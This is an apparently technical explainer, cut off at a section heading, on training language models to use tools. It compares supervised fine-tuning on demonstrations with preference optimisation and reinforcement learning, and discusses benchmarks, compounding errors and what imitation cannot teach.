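# Supervised fine-tuning for tool use: what demonstrations teach and what needs preference or reward signals

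## Tool-using models and three ways of training them

Tool use, or function calling, lets a language model act through other software. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the arguments to pass to it. A separate program executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Assistants that search the web, coding agents that edit files and customer-service systems that issue refunds all work this way.

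Developers usually begin training a model to use tools with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a stronger model doing tasks with tools. Two other kinds of training add a judgement of quality. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own attempts, each with a score. Researchers disagree about how well a model can learn to use tools from demonstrations alone. Some of the disagreement is substantive, but some arises because "SFT" can refer to training on data chosen in very different ways from one paper to another.

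### How a tool call works

For example, an online shop's assistant might have three tools. `get_order` takes an order number and returns what the customer bought, the price and the delivery date. `refund` takes an order number and an amount and pays the money back. `web_search` takes a query and returns search results, and the shop pays a fee for every search.

The model has no direct connection to any of these. What it has is a schema for each one: a machine-readable description with the tool's name, its purpose, and its arguments with their types. The schema for `refund` might look like this:

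```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Pay money back to the customer for one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "In euros"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the provider's software inserts the schemas into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation. The model therefore receives the schemas as text, and the developer pays for them as input tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes).

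Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The model generates tokens as usual, but this time they form a call:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}
```

Generation stops there. A program around the model parses the call, queries the shop's database and appends the result: one kettle, 39 euros, delivered on Tuesday. Lambert calls this program the orchestrator in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*. The model then runs again on the longer text and writes a call to `refund` with the order number and the amount 39. The result confirms the payment, and the model writes a message to the customer. The loop ends because that message contains no call. Working systems also give each call an identifier so that the software can match results to requests. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes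 a flag that marks a result as an error.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's schema and what each call returns, but not the tool's code. If `refund` rejects orders older than thirty days and the schema omits this, the model can find out only from a failed call. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers, but the model's role is the same. In Lambert's account, training for tool use therefore consists of teaching the model when to call a tool, how to format the arguments and how to use the results.

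Toolformer (2023) taught a model to insert calls to a calculator, a calendar and a few other tools into running text. Gorilla and ToolLLM soon extended the idea to large collections of programming interfaces, with more than 16,000 in ToolLLM. Tool use has since grown in scale, and Lambert reports that a single attempt by Kimi K3 during training can span thousands of calls. Kimi K3 is an open model released in July 2026.

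### The model as a policy

To compare training methods it helps to treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given everything so far. Write $q$ for the customer's request, $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of tools, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ for what comes back. In the notation of Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, the history before step $t$ is

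$$h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

and the model samples its next action from $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, h_t, \mathcal{T})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An action, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, define it, is either a tool with its arguments or a final answer. For the shop one should add a question to the customer, whose reply then joins the history much as a tool result does. The full sequence of actions and results for one task is a trajectory, $\tau$.

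The probability of a trajectory splits into two kinds of factor:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, h_t, \mathcal{T}) \; P(o_t \mid q, h_t, a_t).$$

Training the model changes only the $\pi_\theta$ terms, because only they depend on its weights. The $P$ terms depend on the shop's database, the search engine and the customer.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its mask

Each action consists of many tokens, and SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated ones. Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be all the tokens of a recorded conversation, including the schemas, the customer's messages and the tool results. The loss, in essentially the form that *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gives, is

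$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ is everything before token $j$, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens that the assistant wrote and 0 for all others. The only information in this loss is what the demonstrator wrote in each situation. It contains no alternatives and no measure of how good the demonstrated action was.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking user and system text. The model's job is to respond to customers, not to predict their questions, and training on the prompt wastes gradient signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Masking tool results matters more. Without the mask, the shop assistant would be trained to predict that order 4417 is a kettle at 39 euros before the database had returned anything, which is close to training it to make up order records.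 *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, applies the same mask during RL. One of its reasons is specific to RL, where tokens that the model never chose would corrupt the gradient.

The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still conditions on the price in the tool result when it writes the refund call. It can learn to copy that price without learning to make it up.

Developers vary the weights in this loss. *AgentTune* (2026) gives tool calls double weight, on the grounds that a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) divides by the number of unmasked tokens so that long trajectories do not dominate the gradient. Neither change adds information about which actions are good. In the usual setup, no tools run during SFT. The tool results are recorded and every history comes from the demonstrator, so the model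 gets no practice with the consequences of its own mistakes, which is one reason imitation sometimes falls short.

### Preference pairs and DPO

The most common form of preference optimisation is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training item holds a context $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. The change in a response's log-probability since then is

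$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the loss compares this change for the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y^+) - \Delta_\theta(y^-)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. The information here is an ordering: of two responses to the same situation, this one is better.

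When a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number, a demonstration can show the assistant asking for it. A preference pair can also include a plausible mistake, such as a call to `get_order` with an invented number. Training on the pair then lowers the probability of that call relative to the probability of asking the customer. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so the loss can fall even while both responses become less likely.

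Pairs can come from human annotators, from a stronger model, or from the outcomes of the model's own actions. Yuan and colleagues used outcomes. They let their SFT model work through a task, picked points along the way, restored the software environment to its exact state at each point, and sampled different next actions from the same model. They ran every branch to its end, where a program checked whether the task had succeeded. When one action led to success and another to failure, the two became a pair. This produced 1,150 pairs, and the loss covered only the diverging actions, not the steps after them.

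### Rewards and GRPO

In RL the developer supplies a reward function $R(\tau)$ and the model supplies the trajectories. For the shop, $R$ might be 1 if the database ends up with the correct refund and no other change, and 0 otherwise. That is an outcome-only reward, since it ignores how the assistant got there. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, and Xu and colleagues write a version that charges for resources too:

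$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau) - \lambda\,\text{Cost}(\tau)\big].$$

With $\lambda$ above zero, a paid search that contributes nothing lowers the score.

Much of the work on tool use pursues this goal with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or one of its variants. The method comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, and it saves computation by doing without a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. In place of the critic, GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others:

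$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

This number, the advantage, multiplies every token the model wrote in attempt $i$. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_j m_{i,j} \min\big(\rho_{i,j}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,j}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right],$$

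where $m_{i,j}$ is the same kind of mask as in SFT, $M_i$ is the number of unmasked tokens, and $\rho_{i,j}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

If one attempt in four succeeds, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed RL runs, devotes a chapter to this "advantage collapse". GRPO trains the model on how its own attempts scored relative to each other, without showing it the right action. The signal is also coarse. When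 an attempt ends with the wrong refund, training lowers the probability of a correct `get_order` call in that attempt along with the probability of the mistake.

GRPO needs on-policy data, meaning trajectories from the model being trained. The ratio $\rho$ corrects for the small drift between sampling and updating, but it cannot make another model's demonstrations a substitute for the model's own attempts. SFT can train on off-policy data, such as demonstrations from a teacher, and DPO can use both on-policy and off-policy data.

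### Filtered SFT, the method in between

Much of what the literature calls SFT already uses a reward to select the training data. The developer collects many attempts at each task, runs a checker on them, discards the failures and fine-tunes on the rest with the SFT loss above.

In 2023, Toolformer had a model insert candidate calls into text, executed them, and kept only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict. Yuan and colleagues worked on a larger scale and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, carry out tasks in software environments. They kept 30,395 trajectories whose outcomes had passed a check. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on these trajectories raised its score on a test of multi-turn tool use from 30.4 to 60.6. This gain can't be attributed to imitation alone, because the checks had already selected which trajectories the model would imitate.

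When the attempts come from the model itself, filtered SFT lies very near RL. The basic gradient of expected reward is $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)]$, with $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ as the product of the action probabilities. If rewards are 1 or 0, the failures drop out, and what remains is the SFT gradient on the successes. A formula in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* leads to the same place. For RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on drifting from the SFT model, the ideal policy is

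$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\tau)\,\exp\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big).$$

If the reward is either 1 or 0, then as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, only the SFT model's successful trajectories remain, in their original proportions. Filtered SFT imitates these same trajectories.

GRPO makes failed attempts less likely, while filtered SFT discards them. RL also samples new attempts from the improved model after each update, whereas filtered SFT often stops after one round. Neither method helps on a task where every attempt fails, unless a teacher supplies successful ones.

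Verma summarizes a common view that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with checkable rewards teaches judgement. This is roughly right, but SFT can also teach some judgement when the demonstrations have been checked and filtered. Lambert gives a similar account of current practice, in which SFT establishes formatting and tool selection, preference tuning works but has become less popular, and frontier developers concentrate on RL.

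### What good tool use consists of

"Good at tools" covers several properties, and there is no reason to expect one training method to suit them all. In the shop they look like this:

- Format: the call parses and fits the schema, so `amount` holds the number 39 and not the words "full price".
- Choice of tool: the assistant looks up an order with `get_order` and not with a web search, and it copes with tools that were absent from its training.
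- Grounding: order numbers, prices and claims come from the customer, the schemas or the tool results, not from invention.
- Abstention: the assistant asks when the order number is missing, and admits it when no tool can do what the customer wants.
- Recovery: after `refund` returns an error, the next action deals with the cause.
- Cost: the assistant skips a paid search when it would have answered correctly without one; the opposite fault is tool overuse.
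- Exploration: in training, the model finds a working sequence of calls that no demonstration contains.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Many of the published comparisons rely on one test, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. In a typical item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the test, the user asks for the probability of getting exactly five sixes in twenty rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The schema describes a function for binomial probabilities, and the correct output is a call to that function with n=20, k=5 and p=0.6.

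The first version of BFCL tested single-turn calls, the second added user-contributed questions, the third added multi-turn conversations, and the fourth added web search and memory. The counts and weights below are for version 4 and come from *BFCL-v4*, in the documentation for the EvalScope evaluation library.

| Group | Tests | Weight in overall score | What the tests require |
|---|---|---|---|
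| Non-live | 1,150 | 10% | Single-turn calls, on questions that experts curated |
| Live | 1,351 | 10% | Single-turn calls, on questions that users contributed |
| Hallucination | 1,124 | 10% | No call, because none of the tools fits |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% | Calls across a conversation, with state that changes |
| Agentic | 665 | 40% | Web search, and storing and retrieving facts in memory |

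Within the single-turn groups, "simple" tests offer one function, "multiple" tests offer several functions, only one of which is right, and "parallel" tests require several calls at once. The scorer parses the model's call into a syntax tree and compares the function name, the arguments and their types with the reference, so a difference in spacing doesn't affect the score. An example from the hallucination group, in EvalScope's documentation, asks for the area of a triangle but offers only a function for body mass index, so the right response is to make no call.

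The multi-turn group has four parts of 200 tests each. The first contains basic conversations, another leaves out a function the task needs, another leaves out information an argument needs, and the last puts the relevant facts inside long tool outputs. *LoopTool* (2025) explains that the scorer here compares the state of the simulated software after each turn with the expected state. It can therefore accept more than one route to the same result.

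A model that was perfect at single-turn calls and at abstaining but failed everything else would score 30 out of 100 overall on BFCL, so a low total is weak evidence of poor formatting. Totals from version 3 have no agentic part, so they can't be compared with totals from version 4. Multi-turn scores also don't give a general ranking of models. In Yuan and colleagues' own runs, GPT-5.2 scored 28.9 on BFCL's multi-turn group and 89.9 on τ²-bench, a test built on customer-service dialogues, while Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 43.5 and 58.5. BFCL is most informative about format, choice of tool and abstention. It has no separate category for recovery or exploration, and its overall score doesn't account for the number of calls a model makes, so an assistant that made ten needless searches before the right answer could score as well as one that made none.

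## What imitation can and cannot determine

SFT raises the probability of what a demonstrator did in the situations the demonstrator met. This produces a good tool user only if three premises hold. The coverage premise is that the demonstrations cover the situations the model itself will reach. The information premise is that the right action follows from the information in the model's context and weights. The trade-off premise is that the demonstrator made the trade-offs the developer wants, for instance between a better answer and the fee for a search. If all three hold, a model that copies accurately will do about as well as the demonstrator. Most arguments for preference training or RL start from the claim that one of these premises is false.

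### Coverage and compounding errors

The oldest objection to imitation comes from research on robots and video games. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the learner's outputs have no effect on the next example. In the shop's demonstrations, every lookup uses the right order number. If the trained assistant writes 4471 instead of 4417, the lookup adds another customer's toaster order to its context, and the demonstrations may not show how to handle that mistake.

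Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Take a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator's action at step $t$, in the states that the demonstrator reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over all steps. Until its first slip, the learner is in exactly those states. The probability that it has slipped by step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, which is at most $T\epsilon$. Now assume the worst, that every step after a slip costs the full 1. Adding up the steps gives

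$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \epsilon_s \;\le\; T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. On some problems the cost really does grow this fast, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out.

They also give a better bound for tasks where mistakes can be repaired. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, with $\epsilon$ measured in the states that the learner itself reaches. If the demonstrator starts in charge of all $T$ steps and hands them to the learner one at a time, from the beginning, each handover adds at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at that step, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. For a mistaken `get_order` call, $u$ is small because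 the assistant can look again, but for a refund to the wrong customer it may be very large.

Suppose the assistant slips on 2% of steps in a twenty-step task. If it never repairs a slip, every step from the first slip onwards is lost, and the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(1 - 0.98^t\right) \approx 3.7 \text{ steps}.$$

If each slip loses only its own step, the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 steps. Over two hundred steps at the same slip rate, the expected loss is 4 steps for a model that recovers after each slip and about 152 for one that never recovers.

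Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The developer trains a first policy on demonstrations, runs it, and records the states it reaches. The demonstrator then labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there. The developer adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the demonstrator can take some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states.

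DAgger keeps the supervised loss and needs no reward, but changes which states appear in the data. So compounding error is an argument for on-policy data, but not specifically for RL, even though people often use it that way.

Researchers have recently revived the method for language models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a version in which the student begins a software task and a stronger model takes over partway and finishes it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes teacher and student turns within a task, and reports consistent gains over SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation for software agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trajectory and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. Evidence also suggests that $u$ is often small in such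 work. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) traced failed attempts to one early mistake and found that guidance for a few turns afterwards could restore success. The section on recovering from errors discusses whether a model can learn such repairs from recorded data.

### The case that errors need not compound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reopened the question. "Behaviour cloning" is the name for plain imitation in this literature, and they studied it with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that SFT uses. For a deterministic demonstrator and $n$ demonstrated trajectories, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

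$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward, so the demonstrator's term comes first. $R$ is the largest total reward a task can give, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent, a measure of how much there is to learn. The formula has no term for the length of the task.

The earlier bound takes the slip rate per step as given and limits how much reward the learner loses. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a trajectory. A 2% slip rate over twenty steps means a 33% chance of at least one departure. Because the logarithmic loss fits the probability of whole trajectories, this chance falls in proportion to $1/n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$, however long the trajectories are. The slip rate per step must then be lower on longer tasks.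 The proof handles distribution shift by noting that the learner's first departure always happens in a state that the demonstrator reaches, since until then the two have acted alike. The departure can lose at most the whole reward $R$.

The result rests on three assumptions. The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy (realizability). The total reward must have a fixed range, as it does when a refund either succeeds or fails. The difficulty of the learning problem must not grow with the length of the task, which is easier to achieve when the model uses the same weights at every step, as a transformer does. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the error shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but with a fixed reward range it still doesn't depend on length.

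Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, there are classes of policies for which querying the demonstrator during training cannot improve on cloning. Their experiments mostly agree with their theory. Imitators of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did no worse as the tasks got longer. Imitators did get worse with length on a language task that required closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's network, which had to be more complex for longer strings.

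Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail in tool use. A small student may be unable to represent a large teacher's policy, and a demonstrator may act on facts the student never receives. If even the best available policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of steps, the guarantee for a basic form of cloning gains a term that more data does not shrink. This term is proportional to $RH\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For next-token prediction, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that in the worst case no efficient change to the training objective can do much better than an error that grows with sequence length. It leaves open whether access to the demonstrator during training would help.

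Demonstrators also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a demonstrator who follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and a noise policy otherwise. To match the good policy from recorded trajectories alone, a learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 2% noise, this factor is 1.5 at twenty steps and about 600 million at a thousand. Its inverse, $(1-\eta)^H$, is the share of trajectories with no corrupted step. This suggests why discarding bad demonstrations works on short tasks but leaves too few on long ones. If the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about states from its own attempts, the number needed grows only polynomially. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics, training on the student's own attempts clearly beat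 plain cloning when the teacher was noisy and roughly matched it when the teacher was clean.

Under the SFT loss, errors compound when the model copies its demonstrations imperfectly and the task is long. A developer should expect both conditions when distilling a large, fallible teacher into a small student for tasks with hundreds of tool calls. For a refund that takes three calls, the quadratic bound on compounding errors is a poor reason to use anything beyond SFT.

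### Information the demonstrator had and the model lacks

The information premise can fail even if the model reproduces every demonstration perfectly. Suppose the shop records its human agents, who have the customer's account open on a second screen. A customer writes "my kettle arrived cracked", and the agent looks up order 4417. The transcript includes the chat and the lookup but not the second screen. A model trained on many such transcripts learns to respond to a complaint by looking up a plausible order number.

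The mathematics of this is simple. Let $z$ be what the student sees, $r$ what only the teacher sees, $q(a \mid z, r)$ the teacher's policy and $p(a \mid z)$ the student's. The expected loss in excess of the teacher's own randomness splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\text{KL}(q(\cdot \mid z, r)\,\|\,p)\big] = \text{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p) + I(A; R \mid z).$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\bar q$ is the teacher's policy averaged over the possible values of $r$. The student can remove the first part by matching that average. The second part is the information that the teacher's action carries about $r$. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in its own setting, that no update to the student can remove this part. In the shop, the average is a distribution over possible order numbers. It doesn't include asking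 the customer, because the human agents never had to ask.

Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that when such a model samples from an average over hidden facts, this is equivalent to guessing the hidden fact and then acting as confidently as someone who had observed it. The model also asks questions as often as the demonstrator did, regardless of how much it knows itself. Gao's main worry is that if the developer forgets to put a fact into the context, nothing in the model's behaviour reveals the omission.

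A model can also mistake its own guess for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert that leave out this hint correctly gives each box a probability of one half. But in the recordings, whichever box the expert opened held the prize, so once the model has picked a box at random, it predicts the prize with certainty, as if the expert had made the choice.

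In symbols, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what comes back. The model's belief about $\theta$ after its own action follows the first line below, and should follow the second:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ marks an action that the model chose itself, without access to $\theta$. Such an action provides no evidence about $\theta$, so the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out. Ortega and colleagues tested both versions on five simulated slot machines, imitating an expert who usually played the best one. In one run, the imitator that treated its own choices as evidence settled on machine 3 almost immediately and stayed there, winning five times in twenty, although machine 1 was the best. Imitators that followed the second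 line tried several machines and tended to settle on the best one.

The same thing can happen when the shop assistant invents an order number. In the demonstrations, every number the agent typed was the customer's own. After the model writes 4471, the statistics of its training data therefore favor treating the toaster as this customer's purchase. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when observations reveal the hidden fact. Here, a result that included the customer's name would help if the model had learned to check it.

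Their remedy works like DAgger: run the learner, and have an expert who can see $\theta$ label each state the learner reaches. But it addresses a different problem. DAgger would lose most of its advantage over plain imitation if the student could copy the expert's action probabilities exactly, whereas training on recordings would still leave the bias from hidden knowledge, regardless of the model's size or the number of recordings.

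Expert labels on the student's own states do not always help either. *PAST* (2026) gives a small counterexample in which the task is to write $T$ identical binary digits. The student initially writes random digits. The teacher knows in advance the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position. On its own, this teacher always succeeds. But given the digits so far in the student's attempt, the recommended digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already predicts those odds, so distillation changes nothing. For $T = 20$, it still succeeds only about twice in a million attempts. Ordinary SFT on strings the teacher wrote itself would solve this task at once, since each digit in them repeats the one before. The example is artificial, but it shows that labels from a teacher with hidden knowledge can be useless in the states where the student needs help.

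For tools, the most damaging consequence is that the student learns how to use the result of a lookup but not how to look things up. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studies vision models that can zoom in on part of an image. In the training methods it examines, the teacher receives the relevant crop from the start, so it can supervise answers based on a good view but never demonstrates when or where to zoom. Distillation suppressed the students' tool calls. Four published 4-billion-parameter models trained this way also became more likely to agree with false statements about an image, with false-alarm rates 7.7 to 14.3 points higher on one benchmark. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related methods, describes a similar pattern in text, where teachers that already have the answer stop hesitating and their students' reasoning can get worse.

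### Properties that depend on the particular model

The hidden information can also be what the demonstrator already knows. Suppose a strong teacher answers 1,000 questions and searches the web on the 100 it doesn't know. A weaker student would need to search on 500, including those 100. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, it searches on only those 100 and answers the other 400 without the information it needs, even though every demonstration was correct for the teacher. A student that knew more than the teacher would waste money by copying searches it didn't need.

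Searching only when necessary is a self-relative property, meaning that the right behaviour depends on what this particular model knows or can do. Many other properties of good tool use are the same for every model. `amount` must hold a number whichever model writes the call. Any model should ask for an order number that the customer hasn't given, and demonstrations can teach this if the demonstrator has no second screen showing the number. But whether a model should look up the voltage of a kettle depends on whether it would have got it right from memory. Gao gives the example of a calculator that carries a small penalty for each use. A model that clones a person who is better at mental arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even though the model and the person see the same problem.

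John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this to explain hallucination in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The Decoder's report of the talk describes his examples, two questions about Star Wars. If the pretrained model has already learned that Star Wars is science fiction, fine-tuning on that answer teaches it to state what it has learned. If it hasn't learned the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, fine-tuning on the correct answer teaches it to produce a title anyway. Schulman expected the problem to be worse for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. He thought that cloning could teach a model to express doubt or admit a mistake, but that RL was needed to teach it when to do so.

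Goldberg (2023), expanding on the talk, concludes that RL is necessary for questions a model must answer from memory, because nobody knows what the model knows. He makes an exception for tasks where the answer is in a text given to the model, and considers supervised training very effective for them. That exception covers much of tool use, such as copying a price from a `get_order` result, but usually not deciding whether to call `web_search`.

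RL is not necessarily required, because the developer can find out what the model knows. The developer can have the student answer each of the 1,000 questions ten times without the tool and check the answers, then write demonstrations that search where the student usually fails and answer directly where it usually succeeds. SFT on these targets no longer copies the teacher's search rate. Schulman himself advised basing cloning on what the network knows. The section on cost examines several tool-use methods that now build such model-specific targets.

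The reply refutes the claim that the SFT loss cannot teach behaviour that depends on the model's own abilities. It does not show that SFT on a fixed, shared dataset can teach it, because the rebuilt targets are specific to one model and go out of date as training changes what that model can do. Building them also requires a way to check answers, which is much of what RL needs. Part of the disagreement is therefore over what counts as RL. Goldberg includes any method that uses an external scoring function, which would make the rebuilt dataset a product of RL.

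### Trade-offs and the missing price

The trade-off premise concerns what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 90%, and a correct answer is worth one euro to the shop, so the search is worth making at any fee below 20 cents. A sensible demonstrator would produce the same demonstration at 1 cent as at 15 cents. If the fee then rises to 25 cents, the right action changes, but the recordings don't show which searches to drop. A demonstration records the choice but not the fee at which it would have changed. The reward from the previous section, $R(\tau) - \lambda\,\text{Cost}(\tau)$, includes this trade-off explicitly as $\lambda$.

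This also limits what the theorem of Foster and colleagues guarantees. It compares the learner with the demonstrator, who may perform poorly. If the shop's agents ran three searches when one was enough, a perfect clone will also run three.

A developer can partly solve this with data. Demonstrations that state a range of fees in their prompts would let a model learn how the choice depends on the fee. The developer can also collect several successful trajectories for each task and keep the cheapest. In both cases, someone has to work out the right trade-off before training and build it into the examples.

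Even when the examples are perfectly chosen, there is a second difficulty, because no model fits them perfectly. Suppose two trained assistants each give 98% probability to a correct refund of 39 euros. One puts the remaining 2% on a harmless extra lookup, and the other puts it on a refund of 390 euros. The SFT loss at this step is $-\log 0.98$ for both, because it depends only on the probability of the demonstrated action. It therefore can't favour the assistant whose mistakes do less harm. Training can favour that assistant if it uses a reward, or a preference pair with the 390-euro refund as the rejected response.

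Foster and colleagues analyse a richer signal, in which the demonstrator reports both the best action at each state and how much worse every alternative would be. They construct a two-step problem in which this feedback lets the learner succeed after a handful of episodes, while ordinary labels require a number of episodes that can be made arbitrarily large. The benefit appears only when the states come from the learner's own attempts, because adding the same annotations to recorded demonstrations still gives the learner no values for the states it reaches by itself.

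### Whether SFT has a negative signal

A common argument against SFT is that it shows a model what to do but never what to avoid. Goldberg makes a version of this argument from learning theory, that a careless or hostile teacher can mislead a learner by withholding examples, but not if the learner can propose its own answers and be told whether they are right.

Taken literally, the claim that SFT has no negative signal is false. A model's probabilities over next tokens sum to one, so raising one lowers the rest. If $z_k$ is the score (logit) that the network gives to option $k$ before normalisation, $p_k$ its probability and $y$ the demonstrated option, then

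$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y].$$

For simplicity, this example treats each whole action as a single option. A customer has given no order number, and the model assigns 60% probability to a lookup with an invented number, 30% to asking the customer for it, and 10% to a web search. The demonstration shows the assistant asking. One gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the score for asking by 0.7 and lowers the scores for the invented lookup by 0.6 and the web search by 0.1. The new probabilities are about 32% for the lookup, 59% for asking, and 9% for the search. The lookup's score falls the most, although no one marked it as wrong.

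But the push depends on how probable an option is, not on how bad it is. If the 60% had been on an equally good way of asking, SFT would have pushed that down just as hard. SFT also acts directly only in the contexts that the data contain. If the model invents an order number and then does something foolish with the result, there may be no demonstration with that history, and any change SFT makes there comes from generalisation.

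In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT. SPIN adds explicit negatives to SFT by treating the demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the model itself as the rejected one. The extra term lowers the probability of all the model's samples alike, so its expected gradient is zero, because $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\xi)] = 0$. Negative examples from the model's own output therefore add nothing on average unless something, such as a reward or preference label, distinguishes the worse ones from the better ones.

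### Why RL can beat likelihood training at all

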